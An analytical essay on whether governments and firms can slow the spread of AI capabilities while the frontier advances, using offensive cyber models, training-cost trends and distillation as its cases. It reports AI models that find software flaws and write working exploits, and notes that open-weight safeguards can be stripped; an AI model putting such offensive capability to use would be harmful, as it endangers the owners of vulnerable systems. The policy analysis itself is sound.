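# Can the spread of AI capabilities be slowed while the frontier advances?

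## What frontier progress and diffusion mean, and the lag between them

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the highest level of capability that any AI system has reached at a given date. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who first had it to others, whether they can use a system that has it, possess such a system or build one. A handful of companies train systems that can do what no earlier system could, and some months later people with no connection to those companies have systems that can do much the same. Much of AI policy now depends on whether governments and companies can slow diffusion while the frontier keeps advancing. Those who want to try hope to have the benefits of progress without letting anyone download tools for breaking into computers or making weapons. Others want wide diffusion because defenders need the same tools as attackers, competition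 keeps prices down, and they distrust a world in which a few firms or governments hold so much power.

AI hacking capability went from frontier advance to diffusion in 2026. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software and writes exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, not from training in hacking. Opus 4.6, the company's last public model, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, while the new one could find tens of thousands, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic decided against general release. For the moment only one laboratory had the capability, although OpenAI was already finishing a similar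 model.

Anthropic next opened the model to users it chose. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and several dozen other organisations so that they could find and patch security flaws in their own code first. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), and covered $100 million of the bill.

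The public stage of the release went less smoothly. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in late June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* describes Mythos as Fable 5, the public version, without the cybersecurity safeguards. Only vetted organisations could have Mythos.

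The capability then became available to download. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights later that month. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic had given selected defenders a head start because it expected similar models to follow. Writing for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that such models "have now arrived". This was a little under five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

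Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had argued for restriction, so its assessment alone would not settle the comparison. But in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a critic of what he calls fear-mongering about open models, comes to the same view of GLM-5.3. He disputes how much damage the release has done. He first wrote that little had changed since then, and after a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, he still stood by most of that, though nervously.

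### Using, holding and building

Z.ai trained its own model and never needed Anthropic's weights, so an ability spread rather than a particular piece of software. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect capabilities to spread even when the leading developers share nothing, because reproducing a given result keeps getting cheaper. They use "compute efficiency" to mean the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training compute, where compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system.

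However, a capability does not reach everyone in the same form. The Glasswing companies had hosted access to Mythos Preview, which means they could send requests and receive answers while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. With hosted access, the developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. A restricted release is hosted access only for users whom the developer or a government has approved.

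GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify its trained parameters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why people like such models. They run privately without sending data back to the provider, users can adapt them to particular tasks, and no supplier can change or retire them once they are in use. The same properties leave a developer little it can do about misuse. Anyone with the model can strip out its safeguards and pass on copies that nobody can recall, which is why AISI describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model this way as irreversible.

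An actor that has a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical treatment of release policy, separates the date when weights become available from the date when a particular actor can use them effectively. For a model that needs a great deal of compute, the second date may come well after the first.

Building a model is a further ability beyond running one. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and two months later had GLM-5.3, which it made by training the same base model in longer and more varied task environments. A criminal group that downloads GLM-5.3 can run it indefinitely, but having the model doesn't give the group the ability to train the next one. The distinction matters for policy because the available controls affect different abilities. Vetting customers limits use but doesn't restrict a rival's downloadable model. Limits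 on chips mainly restrict building, though they also make it harder to run a large model for many users.

When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market, the frontier advanced but the public frontier, which counts only systems on general sale, did not. Test scores can blur this difference. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared American closed models with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, it switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, so the scores reflect what the developer has, which may be a good deal more than what customers get. Adoption is the part of diffusion in which people and firms put a technology to regular use. A company with a subscription that nobody uses has access to the technology but has not adopted it.

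### What a lag measures

The lag is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it appears among a specified group of others. The same capability can have a different lag for each group. The Glasswing companies were weeks behind Anthropic, while people who wanted to download an equivalent were about five months behind. Among developers, the leader is the one at the frontier, and a follower is one that reaches the same capability later.

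Analysts estimate the lag by testing a follower's new model, finding the older frontier model it most resembles, and counting the months between the two releases. Using this method, AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The method understates the time since the capability first existed, because developers have their models before they release them. Anthropic, for example, had been testing Mythos Preview for weeks before announcing it. If developers start keeping their best models in-house for longer, the published lag could shrink while the real one stayed the same.

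The lag also varies by capability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks it was similar to Opus 4.6 of February 2026, a lag of about four months. The lag can also differ between cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against confusing the discovery of flaws with the development of exploits, and Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 illustrate the difference. On CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5 per cent for its model and 83.8 for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests developing exploits, it reported 54.4 for its model and 78.0 for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified these figures when Z.ai announced them, but if they are accurate, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws and was still some way behind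 at developing exploits.

Commey asks when an actor first obtains an adequate substitute, meaning another route to a good enough version of a specified capability. A rival's model may be an adequate substitute for finding security flaws but a poor one for completing an intrusion.

A lag in months is different from a capability gap, which is the difference between leader and follower on some scale on one date. In November 2026 Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reported results from Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, for tests on simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81 per cent of the objectives and a downloadable DeepSeek model 73 per cent. In the harder of the two scenarios, where the attacker had to cross from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives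 and the DeepSeek model 21. The gap was therefore eight percentage points overall and about 19 in the harder scenario, but neither figure measures how many months DeepSeek was behind.

### The arithmetic of a constant lag

Speed connects the gap to the lag. Suppose the frontier stands at level F today and rises at a steady rate v, so that after time t it stands at F + vt. Followers with a lag of L stand where the leaders stood L earlier, at F + v(t − L). Subtracting one from the other gives the capability gap:

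gap = v × L

A capability that the frontier reaches at date T arrives among the followers at T + L.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient scale for illustrating the lag. The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. If the frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year and followers trail by four months, the gap is 5 points. The leaders would then reach a capability 30 points above today's frontier in 24 months, and the followers would reach it in 28. These figures are illustrative and are not forecasts.

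If the frontier instead rises by 30 points a year and the lag stays at four months, the leaders reach the capability in 12 months and the followers in 16. That is a year earlier than before for the followers, even though nobody has relaxed any controls. To move the followers' date back to 28 months, the lag would have to grow from 4 months to 16. Followers would then be 40 points behind the leaders, compared with 5 at the old speed.

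The frontier's speed matters more the further off a capability is. If the capability is only 5 points ahead, the same doubling of speed brings the followers' date forward from eight months to six, and two extra months of lag would undo the change. For distant capabilities, the frontier's speed affects the followers' date far more than any lag yet measured.

The formula also shows that followers can catch up in time while falling further behind in capability. If the frontier starts advancing twice as fast while the lag falls from four months to three, the gap grows from 5 points to 7.5. Heim and Pilz make a similar point about cost. The efficiency gains that let smaller developers reproduce an old capability also let the biggest spenders reach a new one, so a capability can spread widely while the leaders keep their lead. By the time GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios in tests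 by the security firm Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a different set.

Which of the two quantities matters depends on the concern. If the concern is criminals getting a given hacking tool, what matters is T + L, the date the tool reaches them. A better tool in a laboratory does little to reduce that danger unless defenders can use it. If the concern is a contest between companies or states, the gap matters, because even a small advantage can bring large rewards in direct competition.

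For simplicity, the analysis so far assumes that v and L are constant and independent of each other. This may be wrong, particularly if followers advance by learning from leaders.

### Three claims about policy

Arguments about controlling the spread of AI tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that diffusion lags the frontier, that policy can lengthen the lag, and that policy can stop a capability from spreading at all.

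AISI and CAISI both find that a lag exists, and the dispute is over its length. A measured lag of four months does not show that policy had an effect, because followers would trail for some time even without controls. Showing that policy lengthened the lag requires an estimate of how long it would have been otherwise, which testing models cannot provide. Likewise, a shrinking lag does not show that controls have failed, since it might have shrunk faster without them.

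A lag can be lengthened on a small scale. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks for further safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use the model during that time, in controlled environments. Z.ai did this voluntarily, and it is much less clear whether a government can add months to the lag of companies that would rather not wait. Heim and Pilz think it may sometimes be rational to "buy time", including by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute, so that defences are ready before a dangerous capability becomes common. They call the interval before others catch up the critical period.

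Very few writers defend the claim that policy can stop the spread completely, and many attack it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody can still confine these hacking abilities to benign actors. He may well be right, but "moot" goes too far. GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model at the time, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrower cyber tasks but fell short of it on the longer ones. Z.ai didn't publish a downloadable model comparable to Mythos Preview until two months later, which gave people some time to patch their software.

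Commey's model shows in a few lines why delaying and stopping are so different. An actor shut out of a restricted model has several routes to a substitute: developing one independently, stealing the weights, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities), buying access through an intermediary, or waiting for a rival's release. Suppose each route j succeeds at random at a constant rate λⱼ per year, independently of the others. The actor needs only the first success, and the rates add:

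λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

The average wait is 1/λ. Commey assumes, rather than measures, a baseline rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years. If a government closed routes that made up half of that rate, the average wait would double to 2.1 years, but the chance that the adversary has a substitute within five years would fall only from 99 per cent to 91 per cent. To stop the spread, a government would have to reduce the rate for every route to zero and keep it there, and a single open-weight release of an adequate substitute would permanently defeat the attempt.

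Assuming constant rates overstates how well restriction works if the cost of training a model to a fixed standard keeps falling. Independent development then gets easier every year, so the rate for that route rises however well leading developers guard their weights.

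## How falling costs spread a fixed capability

Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost of training language models also fell. GPT-3 took OpenAI at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from these cases and builds a simple model of how cheaper training affects leading developers and those who follow.

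### The access effect and the performance effect

Money becomes performance in two steps. A developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware determines how many operations b the money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance p comes out of those operations:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The combined function is called compute efficiency. Performance here means only what a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts text. A capability is a task the model can do in the world, and it may appear fairly suddenly once performance passes some level.

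Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same money buys more performance each year. The example here goes a step beyond the paper by treating efficiency as a single multiplier, E, so that performance depends on E × i, where i is investment. A tenfold rise in E then has two effects. A developer with $1 million gets the performance that used to cost $10 million, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A developer who only wants what $1 million used to buy can get it for $100,000, which they call the access effect.

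This mechanism explains Heim and Pilz's point that a capability can spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead. Suppose a capability would take $1 billion of training at today's efficiency, and three developers have fixed budgets of $100 million, $1 million and $10,000. The richest can train it when E reaches 10, the middle one when E reaches 1,000 and the poorest when E reaches 100,000. But by the time the middle developer can train it, the richest can do with $100 million what would take $100 billion today.

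How far in front the leader stays depends on how capability responds to compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that capability scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. On that assumption the gap between a leader (L) and a follower (F) is

gap = k × ln(E_L i_L / E_F i_F)

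where k is a constant. If both have the same efficiency, E cancels out. The gap then depends only on the ratio of their budgets, and rising efficiency neither widens nor closes it. With the paper's average k of 0.168, a thousandfold difference in compute is worth about 1.16 points on its scale. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart.

The result that capabilities spread without any loss of lead therefore depends on equal access to efficiency gains, which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Frontier companies can pay for the best researchers, often find new methods first, and have commercial reasons to keep them secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost no comparable detail for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips. If E_L grows faster than E_F, the lead widens and each capability reaches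 the followers later.

Even when nothing is secret, a small developer who copies the leader's methods may gain less from them than the leader does, because some methods only help much at large scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports experiments on a shrunken GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, in which three improvements that work at any size cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Methods that need a lot of compute, above all the transformer architecture on which modern language models run, can save a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only for developers who can afford to train at that scale. The direction of this difference matters more than the exact numbers, which deserve little weight because the paper classified methods partly by reading the literature rather than by testing them at several sizes.

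Some efficiency gains help followers more than leaders. According to Epoch AI, distillation largely produces an access effect. It makes an existing ability cheap to reproduce but does much less for a developer whose model is already the best teacher available. The methods DeepSeek introduced in its V3 model, however, should also improve performance at the largest scales, so they give leaders a reason to spend more.

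Leaders have been spending more, which breaks another assumption of the basic model, that budgets stay fixed. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that better algorithms alone would raise the capability of a developer with constant compute by about 0.3 points a year, while the frontier rose by 0.55, so a follower on a fixed budget falls further behind.

### From $100 million to $100,000

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears. If the compute needed for it falls by a factor of r every year, the price reaches $100,000 after

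t = ln(1,000) / ln(r)

years. Published estimates of r differ enormously, and four of them give the times below. The middle column assumes that a unit of compute keeps its price. The last adds the improvement in hardware that Pilz and colleagues report for 2006 to 2021, when the computation a dollar could buy doubled roughly every two years.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years to $100,000, algorithms alone | Years to $100,000, with cheaper hardware |
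|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the slowest rate. It compares how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and a newspaper corpus, and fits a formula in which model size and data count for more every year. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval about 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a factor of 3 a year. This covers only pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out everything developers do to it afterwards.

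The factor of 6 is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. Ho and colleagues there put 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks and then asked how much of the rise at the frontier extra compute could explain. Whatever was left over they credited to algorithms. The yearly factor is

r = exp(Δb / k)

where Δb is the yearly rise in capability at constant compute and k is the value of extra compute. They could estimate k only from three families of Meta's Llama models, four models in each. The first two families gave factors of 5 and 4 a year, the third gave 20, and once they allowed for statistical error the range ran from 1 to 50. At the bottom of that range algorithms contribute nothing, and cheaper hardware alone would need about 20 years for the thousandfold fall.

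The two fastest rates, 16 and 60, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The post distinguishes how fast better algorithms push the frontier forward from how fast a capability gets cheaper once somebody has it, which it calls catch-up. Earlier work had tended to mix the two. Catch-up is the rate that matters for diffusion, and it can be faster than frontier progress because a follower knows that the capability is possible, may have heard how it was achieved, and can train on data that a stronger model wrote.

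*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score on a benchmark index falls. For each score, it finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and draws a line through them. The median line shows the required compute falling by a factor of 16 a year, while a weighted average of the lines gives a factor of about 60. I would rely on the median, because a single line greatly raises the average. In the paper's results table, the lines range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year, and the 30,000 comes from less than seven months of data in 2025. Without that line, the weighted average drops from about 60 to about 25.

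A commenter on the post thought the spread showed that the method was unreliable, and added that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. When asked for a forecast, the commenter still expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026. The post's forecast for the coming year was a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200, so the two forecasts were fairly close despite the sharp disagreement about the method.

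The four rates therefore differ partly because they measure different things: pre-training alone or finished models, the frontier or the followers, the 2010s or the past few years. The rest of the variation comes from poor data, since developers seldom disclose how much compute they used and benchmarks saturate too quickly to be tracked for long. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also notes that the statistical approach assumes all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Dropping this questionable assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

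It is also somewhat unclear what the numbers measure. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, including data generated by other models. Some of it may also be a by-product of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which improve efficiency more in larger training runs. The paper estimates that at a very small scale, ten years of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. However, its experiments were tiny, and the figures for large models extrapolate from them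 by about five orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Together with the two catch-up forecasts, this suggests that the cost would fall from $100 million to $100,000 in two to three years, though the evidence is compatible with anything from under two years to ten. The $100,000 covers only the final training run, not staff, failed experiments or data.

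Few of the followers that matter to governments have so little money. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait about 25 months to afford the same capability if costs fell by a factor of 3 a year, 10 months at a factor of 16, and just under 7 months at a factor of 60. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A lag that short suggests that costs are falling at a rate near the top of the published range, that the best followers spend more than a tenth of what the leaders do, or that they get help the cost model leaves out.

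### Will cheap models converge on the best ones?

Falling prices make a fixed capability more affordable, but they don't by themselves shrink a leader's advantage. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the advantage also shrinks. Its "meek" models are those a developer trains on a small, constant budget.

The argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. Loss falls with training compute C along a curve that flattens out:

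L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

L₀ is the part that no amount of compute can remove, and α is about 0.155. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8, for everyone. Both developers start by spending $1,000, and the leader also raises its spending by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

With these values, the gap in loss is widest after a little over three years, at about 0.2. After ten years, the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, but the gap has fallen to about 0.09. After twenty, it would be about 0.01. By then the leader has made nearly all the possible improvement, and the meek developer is slowly making the same improvement while spending $1,000 each time. The timing is sensitive to α, and an older scaling law with a flatter curve puts the widest gap at about ten years.

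This argument assumes that all developers share the gains in hardware and algorithms, that the curve keeps its shape, that the task is to predict text from a fixed source, and that loss reflects something people care about. On the last point, the paper offers evidence from benchmarks, where scores follow an S-shaped curve and the leader's advantage first grows and then disappears. Its evidence from the market is mixed. Models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had closed much of the distance to the best models on one knowledge test. But when the paper compared models of fixed size, a rough proxy for training cost, the gap looked constant or was even growing.

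One reply is that in direct competition, such as trading or litigation, a small difference can be enough to win. Gundlach and colleagues concede that their result may not hold against an opponent who searches for situations that are new to the weaker model.

They are also unsure what happens when developers find new uses for compute. Predicting human text has a limit, since it requires only so many skills. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure at tasks, has no such obvious limit, and neither does training on data the model generates itself. A leading developer that moves to a new use of compute as returns from the old one shrink can widen its lead again.

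A year later, the same MIT group gave a more qualified answer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether cheap models catch up depends on the measure. The gap always closes eventually if the measure has an upper bound, as a test score does. On an unbounded measure, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which is very slow. Most unbounded measures in use grow faster.

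The length of task a model can finish shows how the two kinds of measure come apart. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, and a single mistake ruins the job. The longest task it completes half the time has about

n ≈ 0.69 / ε

steps. A follower with a 1 per cent error rate manages 69 steps, and a leader with 0.5 per cent manages 138. Halve both error rates and the difference in accuracy shrinks from half a percentage point to a quarter, while the difference in task length doubles from 69 steps to 138. Anyone who checks the work after every step will soon stop caring which model they use. Someone who wants to hand over a week's work will still pay for the better one.

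The best chess engines keep improving against one another, but a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so the contest between engines is irrelevant to anyone who only needs to beat humans. Fogelson and colleagues think many dangerous capabilities are similar. If the harm comes once a model can reliably walk a novice through some step in making a weapon, the leaders' more capable models do little to reduce the danger. For such capabilities, they expect limits on chip sales to delay a rival but not stop it. In attacks on a defender who adapts, however, the leader's better model may keep its value.

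Much of the dispute over convergence is therefore irrelevant to whether a fixed capability spreads. The access effect is enough to bring the capability to poorer developers, whether or not the leaders have advanced further. Convergence would, however, change how much the leaders' newer models can help with defence.

### The cost of running a model

Somebody who downloads an open-weight model pays to run it but not to train it. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model, measured per token at a given level of performance, falls by a factor of 9 a year. They chose the slowest of several trends that Epoch AI had found, partly because price wars between sellers can make technical progress look faster than it is. If that rate held, performance equivalent to that of Mythos Preview, which cost $125 per million output tokens in April 2026, would cost about $14 a year later and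 about $1.50 the year after that.

Cheaper inference closes the gap between users faster than cheaper training closes the gap between developers. A user whose cost per token falls tenfold can afford to run a model ten times as large. Developers normally increase training data in proportion to model size, so the larger model takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. The gain stops once the user can afford the best model that developers are willing to sell.

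The price per token can be misleading because models differ in how many tokens they use. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If an older model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 5,000 tokens for a task, the task costs 5 cents. If a newer model costs $1 per million but needs 100,000 tokens, the same task costs 10 cents, twice as much, even though the price per token is 90 per cent lower. Failures also raise the cost. If a model succeeds one time in four and the user can recognise a success, the average cost of getting one is four times that of a single attempt.

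Under MIRI's post, a critic argued that training compute had become a poor guide to cost, since a model with modest training can now reach a high score by reasoning for longer. The author held that running costs are small in absolute terms, and the critic agreed that they would hardly matter for a catastrophically dangerous task. They matter a good deal for ordinary work, where a firm compares them with what the task is worth. A price trend that is decisive for a business may therefore have little effect on a criminal who needs only one attack to succeed.

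Hardware is the remaining obstacle for anyone who wants to run a large model privately. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip of its generation, has 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 640, slightly too little to hold the weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the total to about 336 gigabytes, which fits, usually with some loss of quality. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but this reduces computation, not memory. The memory requirement rules out a laptop, but a company, a university or a criminal group with enough money could rent a suitable server.

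The resources needed to reach a fixed capability may also fall quickly. In MIRI's data, the first model to reach one of the middle levels of the index was Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. About a year later, EXAONE 4.0 reached the same level with 1.2 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. The critic, who had looked closely at the numbers, could not explain the drop. The index averages ten benchmarks, which may overstate a small model's ability, so the two models may not be equally useful outside the tests.

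## How knowledge and models pass from leaders to followers

Cheaper training may not fully explain how closely followers trail the frontier. Leaders also help them, usually without meaning to. Followers read the leaders' papers, hire their staff, and learn from their announcements what is possible. They can also ask a model on sale as many questions as they can pay for. Thieves can copy a model's weights, and some developers give theirs away.

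### How GPT-3 spread

The most careful history of this process is a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for the research group Rethink Priorities. It concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, and draws on nine models. Cottier counted a language model as similar to GPT-3 if its training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took. He also included two models that he regarded as failed attempts to match GPT-3: PanGu-α from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer group EleutherAI.

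According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but the first model as good as GPT-3 with openly released weights, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the paper. OPT-175B was also the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 deliberately.

So another laboratory could build such a model well over a year before outsiders could get the weights of one. DeepMind didn't publish its Gopher paper until December 2021. Cottier thinks this delay, and OpenAI's earlier delay in publishing GPT-3, slowed other developers significantly. Both companies seem to have waited partly to understand the possible harms before many people had access.

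According to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), large language models spread mainly through incremental research until May 2022. Teams made small changes to existing methods and trained their own models of the same class, but none released them. After OPT-175B, models spread mainly through replication followed by open publication. Cottier ranks access to compute as the largest obstacle, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering.

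In *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, Cottier (2022) found that the cost of replicating GPT-3 had fallen significantly in two years because of cheaper chips, published information and open-source software. Even so, only well-funded companies and collaborations between companies, universities and governments had produced models of this kind. Publishing a paper makes a method available immediately, but anyone who wants to use it still needs chips, data, engineers and time to train the model.

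Nine models are a small sample, and nobody can observe how fast they would have appeared if OpenAI had published more or less. Cottier expected his conclusions to change for later models, and several conditions have changed. The leading American companies now publish much less about their methods. Chinese developers release both papers and weights. Companies also sell hosted access to models good enough to teach other models, which makes distillation far more useful than it was in 2020. The wait for a comparable open model has shrunk from 23 months to several months, although the recent estimates use test scores, while Cottier compared individual models.

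### People, and the news that something works

Papers seldom record which experiments failed or how engineers kept a long training run from breaking down. People take this knowledge with them when they change employers. The new employer still needs the compute and a team that can use the knowledge, but it can avoid mistakes the old one already made. Nobody seems to have measured how many months a good recruit saves.

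A recruit probably matters less to a follower that already has strong researchers. Nathan Lambert, the critic of alarm over open models, thinks Chinese and American laboratories have very similar access to talent. Among authors sampled from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Conference authorship is weak evidence of who can run a frontier training programme, but the figures make it unlikely that Chinese developers depend on hiring Americans.

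Leaders also hire from one another, so a ban on such moves would cut off their own supply of experienced staff. California, where many of them are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Trade secret law applies when an employee takes confidential information as well as experience. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

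Even a follower with no paper to read and no recruit from the leader learns from an announcement that a result is possible. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and would be worth $300 million if it worked, and the managers think it has a 20 per cent chance of working. The expected return is $60 million, so they turn it down. Then a rival announces that it has the capability. If the managers now put the chance at 80 per cent, the expected return is $240 million and they go ahead. The news reaches them in a day, but they still have no method and must do all the work themselves, so this route is slower than the others.

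To keep followers from learning that a capability is possible, the leader would have to hide the capability altogether. The leader could not sell the model and would find it hard to warn anyone about what it can do. For example, Anthropic could hardly have asked several dozen organisations to use Mythos Preview to patch their software without revealing that a model could find the flaws.

### Training on another model's answers

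Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the full set of probabilities that a "teacher" assigns to the next token. If the teacher gives each possible token v a probability q(v) and the student gives it p(v), training minimises

−Σ q(v) ln p(v)

A customer with hosted access generally sees only the token y that the teacher chose. The student then has to learn from

−ln p(y)

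Training on a teacher's answers gives the same signal, on average, as training on its probabilities, but each answer carries less information. If the teacher assigns a word a probability of 70 per cent, a student trained on the probabilities gets that figure directly, while one trained only on answers would need about 80 of them to estimate it to within roughly five points. In practice, developers usually want good worked answers to hard questions rather than exact probabilities, and they train the student to write similar answers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert says this is better described as synthetic data, which he considers arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models from day to day.

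NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The project therefore used both an American company's answers and a Chinese company's openly released weights. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

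The student's developer needs a base model, a way to select good answers, and the compute for training. It also needs skill, because a teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse for reasons that are hard to predict. In reinforcement learning, the student has to generate its own attempts at a task and learn from the results. Another model's answers cannot replace these attempts, and Interconnects notes that generating them takes most of the compute.

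A student can still overtake its teacher. Lambert notes that a mid-sized Claude Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation inside Anthropic. But distillation especially helps a developer short of chips, because the teacher's owner has already paid for the compute that produced the answers.

Distillation can also start very soon after a model is released. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign that the company attributes to the Chinese developer MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Training a model on the collected outputs then takes longer.

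### The accusations of 2026

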